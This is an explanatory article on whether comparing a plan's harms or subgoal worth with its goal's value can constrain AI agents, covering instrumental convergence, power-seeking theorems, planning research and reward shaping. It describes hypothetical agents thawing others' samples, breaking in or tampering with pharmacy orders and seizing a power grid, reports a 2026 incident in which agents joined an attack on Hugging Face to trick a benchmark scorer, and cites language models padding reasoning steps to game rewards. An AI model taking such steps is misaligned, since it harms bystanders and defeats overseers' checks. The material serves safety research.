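# Comparing the expected utility of subgoals and goals to constrain an agent's plans

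## Goals, subgoals and expected utility

Comparing the expected utility of subgoals and goals is a proposed way to stop an artificial agent from doing harm while pursuing a harmless goal. Even for a modest task, such as finishing a calculation or passing a test, the plan most likely to succeed may include a step that the agent's designers would never have allowed. Under the proposal, the agent scores the steps of its plan, compares their total with the value of the goal, and drops the plan if it fails the comparison. The terms come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome.

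A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent works out, using a model of the world, to reach an objective. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the ability to make and carry out such plans agentic planning, and his argument for worrying about advanced AI applies only to systems that have it. An agent's terminal goal is what it values for its own sake. A subgoal, or step, is something it brings about to help reach a terminal goal. Money, for example, is a subgoal for most people but a terminal goal for a miser. The distinction depends on why the agent wants something, not on how large it is, so a small terminal goal can have an enormous subgoal.

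A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since few actions lead to one outcome for certain, the agent weights each number by its probability and adds up the results. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P(w | A) × U(w)

where w runs over the possible outcomes, U(w) is the utility of w, and P(w | A) is the probability of w if the agent does A. An expected utility maximiser picks the plan for which this sum is largest. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, lists what the agent's preferences must look like for such a description to fit. They must cover every pair of outcomes, never run in a circle, contain no sudden jumps, and satisfy an "independence" condition, on which mixing two options with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. The numbers themselves have no natural zero or unit. Doubling every utility,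 or adding ten to each, changes no choice.

Real systems may not meet these conditions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) adopts them as an account of what it means to be good at choosing means to any end. Tarsney also doubts the common argument that optimisation must turn any capable agent into a maximiser.

Suppose an agent in a laboratory has one terminal goal, to finish a calculation by midnight. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The agent can run the job on its own share of the electricity, with a 90% chance of finishing on time. Or it can first switch off the freezer next door, which holds another team's tissue samples, and use the spare power to raise the chance to 91%.

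Freezer on: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

Freezer off: 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.91

The agent switches the freezer off. Neither sum includes the samples: an outcome in which the calculation finishes scores 1 whether they thaw or survive, so losing them doesn't lower the expected utility. The agent isn't hostile to the other team, and would guard the freezer if the calculation needed it. But because nothing counts against switching it off, an advantage of one in a million would lead to the same choice as one in a hundred. Making the goal less important doesn't help either. If the finished calculation is worth half as much, both sums halve and their order stays the same. A better planner is more dangerous here, because it considers more plans and so finds more ways to gain a small advantage by destroying something its goal leaves out.

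### Instrumental convergence

The harm to the samples depended on how things happened to be wired, but according to the instrumental convergence thesis, some steps of this kind help achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this idea in 2008 using the example of a chess-playing robot. In a passage that Clark quotes, he wrote that without special precautions the robot "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself", and that it will also resist being turned off and gather resources at other people's expense. Nobody has to program these tendencies in, because the robot can't win games without power and can win more of them with more computers.

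The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis in its usual form in 2012. He argued that achieving certain subgoals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

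*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. The universe is divided into separate regions, each in some state, and the agent takes one action in each region at every time step. Some actions consume resources and others produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. It assigns a utility to each region's final state and follows the feasible strategy with the highest sum. The agent is "indifferent" to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state the region could be in, as it does for the region containing the tissue samples.

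Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from such a region if the agent can do so with a strategy that returns whatever it borrows, and if those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Strategies that leave the region alone can reach at most some total utility u elsewhere, while a strategy that extracts the resources reaches more than u. The region itself adds the same constant to both totals, so no strategy that leaves it alone is optimal.

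A further theorem drops the assumption that the agent is completely indifferent to the region. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. If the extra resources raise utility elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. In the laboratory example, samples worth 0.005 to the agent would still thaw, because preserving them yields 0.905 and letting them thaw yields 0.91. Samples worth 0.02 would survive, because preserving them yields 0.92.

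Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of m cells that read 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into X, and it can spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It maximises the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has a weight of zero and the others start with at least m zeros between them, the agent burns every cell in the zero-weight region, or all but one. If it left two cells unburned there while a 0 remained elsewhere, it could score higher by burning one of them and using the energy to flip that 0. If the region has a positive weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and sets the other cells to 1 or burns them. In both cases, inhabitants who have their own preferences about the pattern of 0s and 1s lose out.

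Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that mines the asteroids still has no reason to spare the Earth, as long as stripping the biosphere yields more resources than it uses. Plentiful resources in space are therefore no reason to expect a powerful agent to ignore people. Trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, but in the model the agent trades only when it gains more by trading than by taking.

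These replies depend on the model's assumptions. The agent is more or less omniscient, is not part of the world it acts on, and faces regions that affect one another only through its stock of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that a real program that relies on rules of thumb might never find the strategies in their theorems. They also say that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already found Omohundro convincing.

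### Doubts about the thesis

In the model, only the final state counts, so the agent cannot care about what it does on the way. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks this assumes too much. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π might prefer not to stop to take anyone's atoms. He also thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that something would be valuable to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to get it because trying would take time and he would likely fail.

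To examine the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. Each possible world is assigned a number for how well it would satisfy her. The expected number is the same for every world, deviations above and below it are equally likely, and knowing some of the numbers gives no information about the rest. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is therefore as likely to prefer the first as the second.

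An asymmetry appears when there are three or more options. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. That root is 1 for an option with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes, because averaging makes extreme values less likely. An option with a wider spread is more likely to rank first (and also last), so Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The lean can be slight, as in Gallow's illustration, where her chances of choosing the three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

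Decisions in several stages produce two more biases. Other things equal, Sia favours choices that lead to further choices, because the best of many later prizes will probably beat the single prize on offer now. In many decisions she is also more likely than not to keep her present desires, because she will then later pick what she now prefers, which she might not do with new desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition. The bias towards further choices can even work against survival. For example, it favours playing Russian roulette if the safe option ends the game and each round Sia survives brings another choice. He concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", with some grains of truth.

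Clark replies that the argument for self-preservation doesn't need to assume that an agent's desires are drawn at random. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early lowers the chance of achieving it, whatever the goal is. That seems right, but it establishes only the direction of the incentive, and Clark grants that we can't make a prediction from an incentive without knowing its size.

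Tarsney's results support the thesis more than Gallow's do. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) available to it. He considers an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, by a process that favours no outcome in advance and can produce any function, though it almost never makes all outcomes equal. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and some others, the agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A also offers every slight variation on each of B's lotteries, the agent chooses A with probability 1, because it can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A.

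Real choices seldom have this form, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In the four-outcome version of his construction, an agent in the first position can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome (utility 0, and 1 for the others) has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that only wants one outcome (utility 1, and 0 for the others) has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

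The thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for a maximiser than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and requires the agent to give up other things it values. He also notes that an agent might be strongly averse to some kind of action, in which case nobody can be certain that the agent will take it, however useful it would be.

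Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about agents with several goals. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to establish that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the best-known theorems do so.

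Thorstad disagrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares less than it seems. He doesn't rob the bank because, by his own values, he would lose more than the money is worth to him, and in their model an agent with values like his wouldn't rob it either. It remains open what else an artificial agent will value and how heavily, and no theorem about random desires can settle that. As a small piece of evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he admits is far from the best, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds.

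An agent's refusal in conversation is only weak evidence that it would refuse in the middle of a long task, and an incident in July 2026 suggests that it might not. OpenAI had agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing tasks that many agents believed were impossible. The report concludes that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, though the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

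Nobody has established that these agents maximise expected utility, and they acted partly because they were inclined to help their fellow agents. But they recognised the harm in their reasoning and did not give it enough weight to stop. A comparison rule would make this weighing explicit by comparing a score for the steps with the value of the goal. Can such a comparison make an agent refuse a harmful plan?

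## The comparison rule and its versions

A comparison rule compares the total score of a plan's steps with the value of its goal. The scores could measure the harm each step does, so that a high total counts against the plan. They could also measure how much each step is worth to the agent. For example, control of a power grid would be useful for far more than finishing one calculation, so a plan that seizes the grid to finish the calculation looks out of proportion to its goal, even if nobody has scored the seizure as harmful.

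Let G be the value of the goal, p the probability that the plan achieves it, H the total harm of the steps, and W their total worth to the agent. The rule then has three versions:

Net-benefit test: proceed if p × G > H

Proportionality test: proceed if H < k × p × G

Worth test: refuse if W > G

A plan passes the net-benefit test if the value of the goal, discounted by the chance of missing it, is greater than the harm. Under the stricter proportionality test, the harm must be less than a fraction k of that discounted value, where the designers fix k in advance. Setting k to one quarter is equivalent to counting every harm four times in the net-benefit test. The worth test needs no measure of harm, so the designers would not have to foresee every way of doing damage. But it does not work as intended, because a step that the agent takes only as a means gets its worth from the goal.

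All three versions add the scores of separate steps, which makes sense only if the score of one step doesn't depend on the others. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, take the exact condition, additive independence, from decision theory. It holds if the agent's preferences depend only on how likely each feature of the outcome is, and not on which features occur together. In their example, a decision maker who meets the condition is indifferent between two coin tosses. One leads to being either poor and famous or rich and anonymous, and the other to being either poor and anonymous or rich and famous.

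Harms often break this condition. Suppose a plan might cut a hospital's mains power or drain its backup generator, and each failure scores 1. A plan that is certain to cause exactly one failure has the same expected score as a plan with an even chance of causing both or neither. The scores are equal even though losing both power sources could kill patients and losing only one would be an inconvenience.

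In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock gives a practical reason for adding values anyway. If 150 simple features matter to an agent, a ranking of all their combinations would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent that assumes values add up needs only about 300, plus a separate entry for each exception. For example, a bowl of vanilla ice cream is worth much less straight after a dill pickle. The agent still has to know about such exceptions, as it would with the mains and the generator.

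### Fetching the medicine

Suppose an agent has to fetch a medicine with a utility of 10. If it queues at the pharmacy, it loses time scored at 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, because the shop may close first. If it breaks in through the back door, it does harm scored at 4 and succeeds with probability 0.99.

Queue: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

Break in: 0.99 × 10 − 4 = 5.9

Both plans pass the net-benefit test, and an agent that picks the plan with the larger net benefit will queue. If queueing is impossible, breaking in is the only plan left, and it still passes the test. Under a proportionality limit of one quarter, the harm of breaking in must be below 0.25 × 9.9, or about 2.5. The harm exceeds this limit, so the agent goes home without the medicine.

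If the medicine is worth 1,000, perhaps because the patient will die without it, breaking in passes both tests easily, since its harm of 4 is far below a quarter of 990. Its expected utility is also higher, at 986 against 799 for queueing. A much smaller increase would have been enough. Breaking in becomes better than queueing once the medicine is worth more than about 15.8, because the extra 0.19 chance of success then outweighs the extra 3 points of harm. It meets the one-quarter limit at about 16.2.

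Many people would break into a pharmacy to save a life, so this verdict may be right. But the agent would do the same for anything its designers had scored at 1,000, even if they had scored it too high by mistake.

The agent can also tamper with the pharmacy's computerised orders so that a courier brings it medicine set aside for somebody else. This succeeds with probability 0.999. It scores 0 because nobody thought to list it as a harm.

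| Plan | Chance of success | Listed harm or cost | Net benefit, medicine worth 10 | Net benefit, medicine worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0.8 | 1 | 7 | 799 |
| Break in | 0.99 | 4 | 5.9 | 986 |
| Tamper with orders | 0.999 | 0 | 9.99 | 999 |

Tampering ranks first whatever the medicine is worth. A stricter proportionality limit makes no difference, since 0 is below any positive limit. Pollock's scheme for storing values has the same gap, because it treats any state without an entry as neutral. That default keeps the list of values short, but a comparison rule that uses it won't block a plan for causing a harm that isn't on the list.

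### The net-benefit test and plain maximisation

An agent that maximises expected utility may already take harm into account. Suppose its utility is G if it achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't, minus the harm. The expected utility of a plan is then p × G − H, where p is the probability of achieving the goal and H is the expected harm. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0, so a plan passes the net-benefit test exactly when it has a higher expected utility than doing nothing.

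A maximiser that can choose to do nothing would never pick a plan with a lower expected utility than doing nothing. Apart from ties, every plan it picks therefore already passes the test, and if no plan passes, it does nothing, so adding the test changes none of its choices.

The test can make a difference if the agent's own utility function leaves out the harm, as it did for the laboratory agent that switched off the freezer. Such an agent maximises the probability of reaching its goal. Haddawy and Hanks recall their earlier proof that this is the same as maximising expected utility only if utility has two values, one for every course of events that ends with the goal achieved and a lower one for every course that doesn't. If the pharmacy's back door also affects utility, the two kinds of planning can lead to different plans.

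Even for an agent of this kind, the test is a weak safeguard. Tampering aside, suppose the agent ranks plans by their chance of success and then tests the top one. It ranks breaking in first, finds that 9.9 is more than 4, and goes ahead, although queueing was available and had a higher net benefit. If the harm score had been part of its utility function, it would have queued. Designers who can write a harm score for the test could put the same score in the utility function, where it would also affect how the agent ranks plans.

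The argument depends on doing nothing being worth 0, which isn't always true. Suppose a neighbour will bring the medicine with probability 0.7 if the agent stays at home. Doing nothing is then worth 7 and breaking in is worth only 5.9, so breaking in makes things worse even though it passes the test. To correct this, the agent should count only the rise in probability from 0.7 to 0.99, which is worth 2.9 and doesn't justify a harm of 4. With this correction, the agent compares breaking in with doing nothing, as a maximiser would.

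A more basic objection to treating the test as redundant is Pollock's (2003) argument, in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, that no real-world agent can choose plans by maximising. An agent that can construct one plan for a goal can usually construct infinitely many, and there may be no best one. The agent has to act before it has considered them all, so it needs a rule for accepting a plan it has already found. If it has found only one plan, the alternative is to do nothing, and it should accept the plan if the plan's expected value is positive.

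When the agent already has other plans, Pollock merges them into a "master plan" M and judges a new plan P by how much it adds:

MEU(P, M) = EU(M + P) − EU(M)

The value of a new plan depends on what else the agent plans to do. A sumptuous dinner may be worth a lot in general but little to an agent that also plans to enter a pie-eating contest just before it. A new plan may also ruin an old one, a loss not counted in the new plan's own expected value. Pollock's agent accepts a change to its master plan if the change has positive marginal expected utility (MEU), and replaces the master plan if it later thinks of something better. Pollock contrasts this with satisficing, where the agent accepts any plan that reaches a set level.

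On Pollock's account, a form of the net-benefit test determines which plans a limited agent acts on, but it gives no protection beyond what the agent's utilities already provide. An agent that thinks of breaking in first, and has to act before it thinks of queueing, will break in.

A rule that protects people from mistakes in the utilities or probabilities would sometimes have to reject plans that appear to have a net benefit. The essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* grants that such a refusal is "sheer nonsense from the perspective of classical decision theory", but defends it for people. It argues that human minds run on "corrupted hardware", which can make seizing power for oneself seem righteous and altruistic. Feeling that a power grab would help the tribe is therefore poor evidence that it would, and people do better to follow a rule against it even when they calculate a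 net benefit.

A similar argument supports the proportionality test. With a limit of one quarter, any plan that passes would still have a net benefit if its true harm were four times the estimate. This helps if the agent tends to underestimate harms by a modest factor, but the test can't catch the tampering, because the agent estimates its harm at zero and four times zero is still zero.

### Precedents in planning research

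Planning researchers developed much of this arithmetic to stop programs from using more resources on a goal than it is worth. In classical AI planning, a goal is a condition that is either true or false when the plan ends, and every plan that makes it true is equally good. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences from the 1990s and found that 55 of the 67 papers with a planning algorithm and a clear definition of success treated goals this way. Such a planner can't act on a request to run some errands but use little fuel.

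Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. It might get them quickly or slowly, and it might slip on a peel along the way, so some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without. They define a goal as something the agent prefers to have, other things being equal, but other things often aren't equal, so achieving a goal can lower the agent's expected utility. They also warn that when a planner splits a compound goal into subgoals, the agent may not want the individual subgoals, which may have bad side effects of their own.

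Haddawy and Hanks's solution is to give each goal its own utility function and add one for resources. In its additive form, the utility of c, a complete course of events, is

U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + kᵣUᵣ(c)

where U₁ to Uₙ measure how far c satisfies each goal, and Uᵣ covers time, fuel, money, and wear and tear on equipment. The ratio of any two weights is the rate at which the agent will give up one thing for the other. A goal can be partly satisfied, and the agent can give up some of it to save fuel. Goals that matter only in combination, such as having a truck both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., have to go in as a single goal, because the sum can't represent their interaction.

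Pollock calls the bad side effects of a plan "execution costs". He thinks an agent can presume that a plan likely to achieve its goal is good, unless these side effects overwhelm the value of the goal. His wording is close to that of the net-benefit test, but his agent weighs all of a plan's effects, including good ones it didn't aim for.

Net-benefit planning, which dates from 2004, turns the comparison into a standard problem for planning software. Benton, Do and Kambhampati describe it as a search for the plan with the best trade-off between the utility of the goals it achieves and the cost of its actions. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, write the utility of a plan π as

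u(π) = Σ u(g) − c(π)

where the sum runs over the optional goals g that π achieves, and c(π) is the total cost of its actions. The empty plan has no actions and costs nothing. So if none of the goals is compulsory, the best plan never has a negative utility, for the same reason that a maximiser never does worse than doing nothing.

Keyder and Geffner prove that a planner can represent the utilities of optional goals as costs. They add a final stage that handles each optional goal. If the plan has achieved the goal, the planner can "collect" it at no cost. If not, the planner must "forgo" it at a cost equal to the goal's utility. The plan with the lowest total cost in the new problem is the plan with the highest utility in the original problem.

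In the medicine example, if both queueing and breaking in were certain to work, the total loss would be 1 for queueing, 4 for breaking in, and 10 for doing nothing. Each total is 10 minus the plan's utility, so ranking the plans by lowest loss gives the same order as ranking them by highest utility. This version counts the goal's value as a loss if the plan misses the goal, and adds it to the losses from the steps.

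This translation worked well. On problems from a 2008 planning competition, the winner of the net-benefit contest solved 71, and the best ordinary cost-minimising planner solved 78 after translation. Keyder and Geffner extend the method to conditions that a plan should avoid, for example by adding a penalty of 10 if two facts are both true at the end. A designer could use such penalties for harms, including a joint penalty for the hospital's two power failures, but somebody would still have to write each one down.

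All of this assumes that costs and goals share a common scale. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) reserves the name "oversubscription planning" for problems where they don't, so the planner can't subtract costs from goal values and has to keep the total cost within a fixed bound. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) gives the optional goals no utilities at all, on the assumption that users' preferences are hard to elicit and don't fit a utility function. Its software works out which goals depend on one another, so users can weigh the goals themselves. If harm to a stranger and the value of an errand also lack a common scale, all the comparisons of harm with goal value are meaningless.

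Some planners also score steps one at a time. *Automated Tactical Decision Planning Model with Strategic Values Guidance for Local Action-Value-Ambiguity* (2018) follows Muller and Karpas in defining an action's net utility as the value of the facts it brings about minus the value of the facts they replace. If an intact door is worth 3 and a broken one 0, breaking it scores −3. A planner can use these scores to drop every step after the last one with a positive score. The shortened plan is worth at least as much as the original, and its total action cost is no higher.

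Temporary harm does not affect the total score. An agent that breaks the door and then mends it scores −3 and +3, for a total of 0, however frightened the pharmacist was in between. To count the fright, the designers would have to treat it as a lasting change with its own value, or score what happens during the plan as well as how it ends.

### A proposal from the Effective Altruism Forum

Most of these researchers were trying to save resources, but *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to an AI that might try to take over the world. It responds to a familiar exchange in which one person proposes a safe goal, adds a constraint each time someone else finds a loophole that ends in disaster, and eventually gives up. According to titotal, giving up is a mistake because each constraint can make a takeover harder, and an early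 system may not be capable enough to get around them all.

The designers also don't have to close every loophole. Subjugating humanity is only a subgoal for such an AI, so the AI won't pursue it if the penalty is larger than the utility the subgoal adds. This compares the harm with what the harmful step adds, not with the whole value of the goal. For the medicine worth 10, breaking in instead of queueing adds 1.9 in expected goal value but 3 in harm, so the agent queues. For the medicine worth 1,000, breaking in adds 190, so the agent breaks in unless the penalty is larger too. The penalty therefore has to grow with the value of the goal, and titotal also suggests limiting how much the goal can be worth.

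One commenter objected that severe constraints make systems safe but not very capable as agents. An AI that considers only the next minute, for example, will be bad at long-term planning. Titotal answered that every application probably has some constraints that would greatly reduce the risk, and that developers have strong reasons not to build murderous machines. The commenter was still unsure that this would work for systems meant for long-term, large-scale planning. Titotal replied that even a loose limit can help, because an AI that gains nothing from making more than a trillion paperclips has far less reason to take over the world than one whose goal is to make as many as possible.

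Titotal's argument relies on a penalty that covers the harmful step, but no penalty covered the tampering. Adding constraints one at a time, which titotal compares to debugging, would fix that once somebody noticed, but by then the medicine might already have gone to the wrong patient.

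## What a subgoal is worth

The instrumental value (IV) of a step is how much the step raises the expected utility of the agent that takes it:

IV(step) = EU(plan with the step) − EU(plan without it)

This is Pollock's marginal expected utility, applied to one step instead of a whole plan. Suppose the agent has a single goal, worth G if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and nothing else affects its utility. If the step raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, then

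IV(step) = p₁ × G − p₀ × G = (p₁ − p₀) × G

No single step can be worth more than the goal, because a step can't raise the probability of achieving the goal by more than 1. For example, switching off the laboratory freezer was worth only 0.01 to an agent whose goal was worth 1.

The value of a step also depends on what the agent would do without it. Leaving harm aside, breaking into the pharmacy is worth 9.9 to an agent that would otherwise go home without the medicine, but only 1.9 to one that would otherwise queue. A step the agent could easily replace is worth little, even if the current plan would fail without it.

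### Adding up the steps

A single step always passes the worth test, but the total worth of several steps, W, can exceed G, depending on how the agent calculates it.

Suppose that to fetch the medicine, which is worth 10, the agent has to collect a prescription from the doctor and then hand it in at the pharmacy. Both steps are certain to work and harm nobody. The agent values the prescription by assuming that it will make the trip to the pharmacy. With the prescription the plan is worth 10 and without it 0, so the prescription is worth 10. By the same reasoning, the trip to the pharmacy is also worth 10. The two steps total 20, which is more than the medicine's 10, so the agent refuses a harmless errand.

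The agent has counted the same 10 twice. In general, for a plan with n necessary steps and probability p of success, this method gives a total of n × p × G, so the plan fails the test whenever n × p is greater than 1. A two-step errand with a 40% chance of success would pass, with a total of 8, but it would fail the test if its chance of success rose above 50%. The more reliable errand would pass if the agent described both steps as one, because a single step worth 10 doesn't exceed the goal.

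The method can also undercount the value of subgoals. If the agent orders the medicine from two couriers, each certain to deliver, then each order is worth 0 given the other. Their total is 0, although the agent would have no medicine if it placed neither order.

The agent can avoid both errors by crediting the steps in order, with later steps left undone. Each step's credit is then the expected utility of the plan up to and including that step, minus the expected utility of the plan up to the step before. The prescription alone achieves nothing, so its credit is 0. Adding the trip to the pharmacy raises the expected utility from 0 to 10, so the trip gets 10. If the agent credited the trip first, the trip would get 0 and the prescription 10. Averaging over the two orders would give each step 5. The total is 10 in every case, because the intermediate values cancel:

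W = EU(all steps) − EU(no steps) = (p₁ − p₀) × G

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success with none of the steps and with all of them. The total can't be greater than G, so the agent never refuses anything. Breaking in scores 9.9 and tampering with the orders scores 9.99, and both pass. A lower limit doesn't fix this, because the total measures only how much the plan improves the chance of success. With a limit of 9, the agent would refuse both plans, but also the harmless errand.

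### Steps that serve other goals

The worth test can rule out a step if the step helps with more than the task. Suppose the laboratory agent could seize the power grid, which would raise the chance of finishing its calculation from 0.9 to 1. If the calculation is worth 1, the grid is worth 0.1 for that task alone. If the agent also has other goals with a total value of 50, and the grid raises the chance of achieving each of them by 0.2, the grid is worth another 10. The total of 10.1 is far more than the calculation is worth, so the agent refuses to seize the grid.

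This works only if the agent compares the total with the value of the task. If it compared 10.1 with 51, the value of all its goals, the check would allow the seizure. If finishing the calculation were the agent's only goal, the grid would be worth 0.1 and the agent would seize it. Designers can avoid this second problem by giving the agent auxiliary goals that it uses for measurement but doesn't pursue, as in some impact penalties.

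Even then, the test picks out widely useful steps, which are not always harmful. Learning to use new software might help with all of the agent's other goals. If it raised the chance of each by only 0.05, it would be worth 2.5 and the agent would refuse to learn it. Switching off the freezer helps only with the calculation, so it is worth 0.01 and passes.

### Rewarding subgoals directly

In all these calculations, a step gets its worth from the goals it serves. Designers sometimes also give subgoals a value of their own, especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that earns reward only at the goal may take a very long time to reach it by accident, so designers add bonuses for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can change what the agent learns to do.

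In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a short road on which every move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designers add a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward has a total reward of 2 and a move back still has a reward of −1. The agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so with unlimited time it can collect more reward by never reaching the goal.

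Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which bonuses are safe to add. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. The lower it is, the less later rewards count. On Klassen's road, where γ is 1, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designers added any bonuses.

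*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the effect on the agent's total reward over T moves:

shaped total = original total + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last cancel, as the intermediate values did when the agent credited its steps in order. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the task never ends, the other extra term shrinks to 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designers can remove that term by setting the final potential to 0. The bonuses then change the total by the same amount for every policy (a rule for choosing actions), so the best policies stay the best.

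Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. For any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is optimal under the original one. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but its designers would need to know something about that environment to be sure.

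Potentials can represent subgoals too. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a final square. Each time the agent completed one of these subgoals, the potential rose by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole task. Potentials like this substantially reduced the agent's learning time. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, which designers can usually only estimate.

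The theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys methods that revise the bonuses during training. It finds that the relation between how fast the bonuses change and how stably the agent learns is still unresolved.

The theorem implies that a bonus or penalty of this form never changes which plans are best, so it can't make an agent give up a harmful plan that was already the best one available. Suppose the designers give every state with a broken pharmacy door a potential of −4. The agent loses 4 when it breaks the door, but if the task ends in a state with potential 0, it gets the 4 back. To deter the break-in, the designers would have to make the loss permanent, and they would then need a justification other than the theorem.

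Rewards for single steps have caused similar trouble in language models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it both for correct answers and for each reasoning step that a second model rated as correct. It learned to write many useless steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the sensible steps scored above 0.9 and the useless ones between 0.1 and 0.2, but there were so many useless steps that the total passed 146. The model was less accurate after training than one rewarded only for correct answers.

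Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at 0, so good steps get no reward and bad steps get a negative one. The other rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so most of the scores cancel when the rewards are added up, much as potentials do. Both made training more stable.

*Stop Summation* (2025) also attributes the problem to summing step rewards, and proposes taking their minimum instead. In one of its experiments, the scoring happened to penalise solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. The two-step errand could pass the worth test in the same way, by being written as one step.

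### Means treated as ends

Bonuses for steps can also arise unintentionally when a system learns what people want from their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She could make the same choice because she likes vegetables or because she dislikes them but wants to be healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

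Marklund and colleagues built a three-state model to find out how much damage this confusion can do. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. The people who built the agent want the highest average reward per time step.

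Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends 98% of its time in the common state, but the occasional 100 gives it an average reward of about 0.97. Suppose the reward function is correct except that it gives 5 for the instrumental goal instead of −1. The agent would get 5 at every step by staying there, but an average of only 1.03 by moving on. It therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

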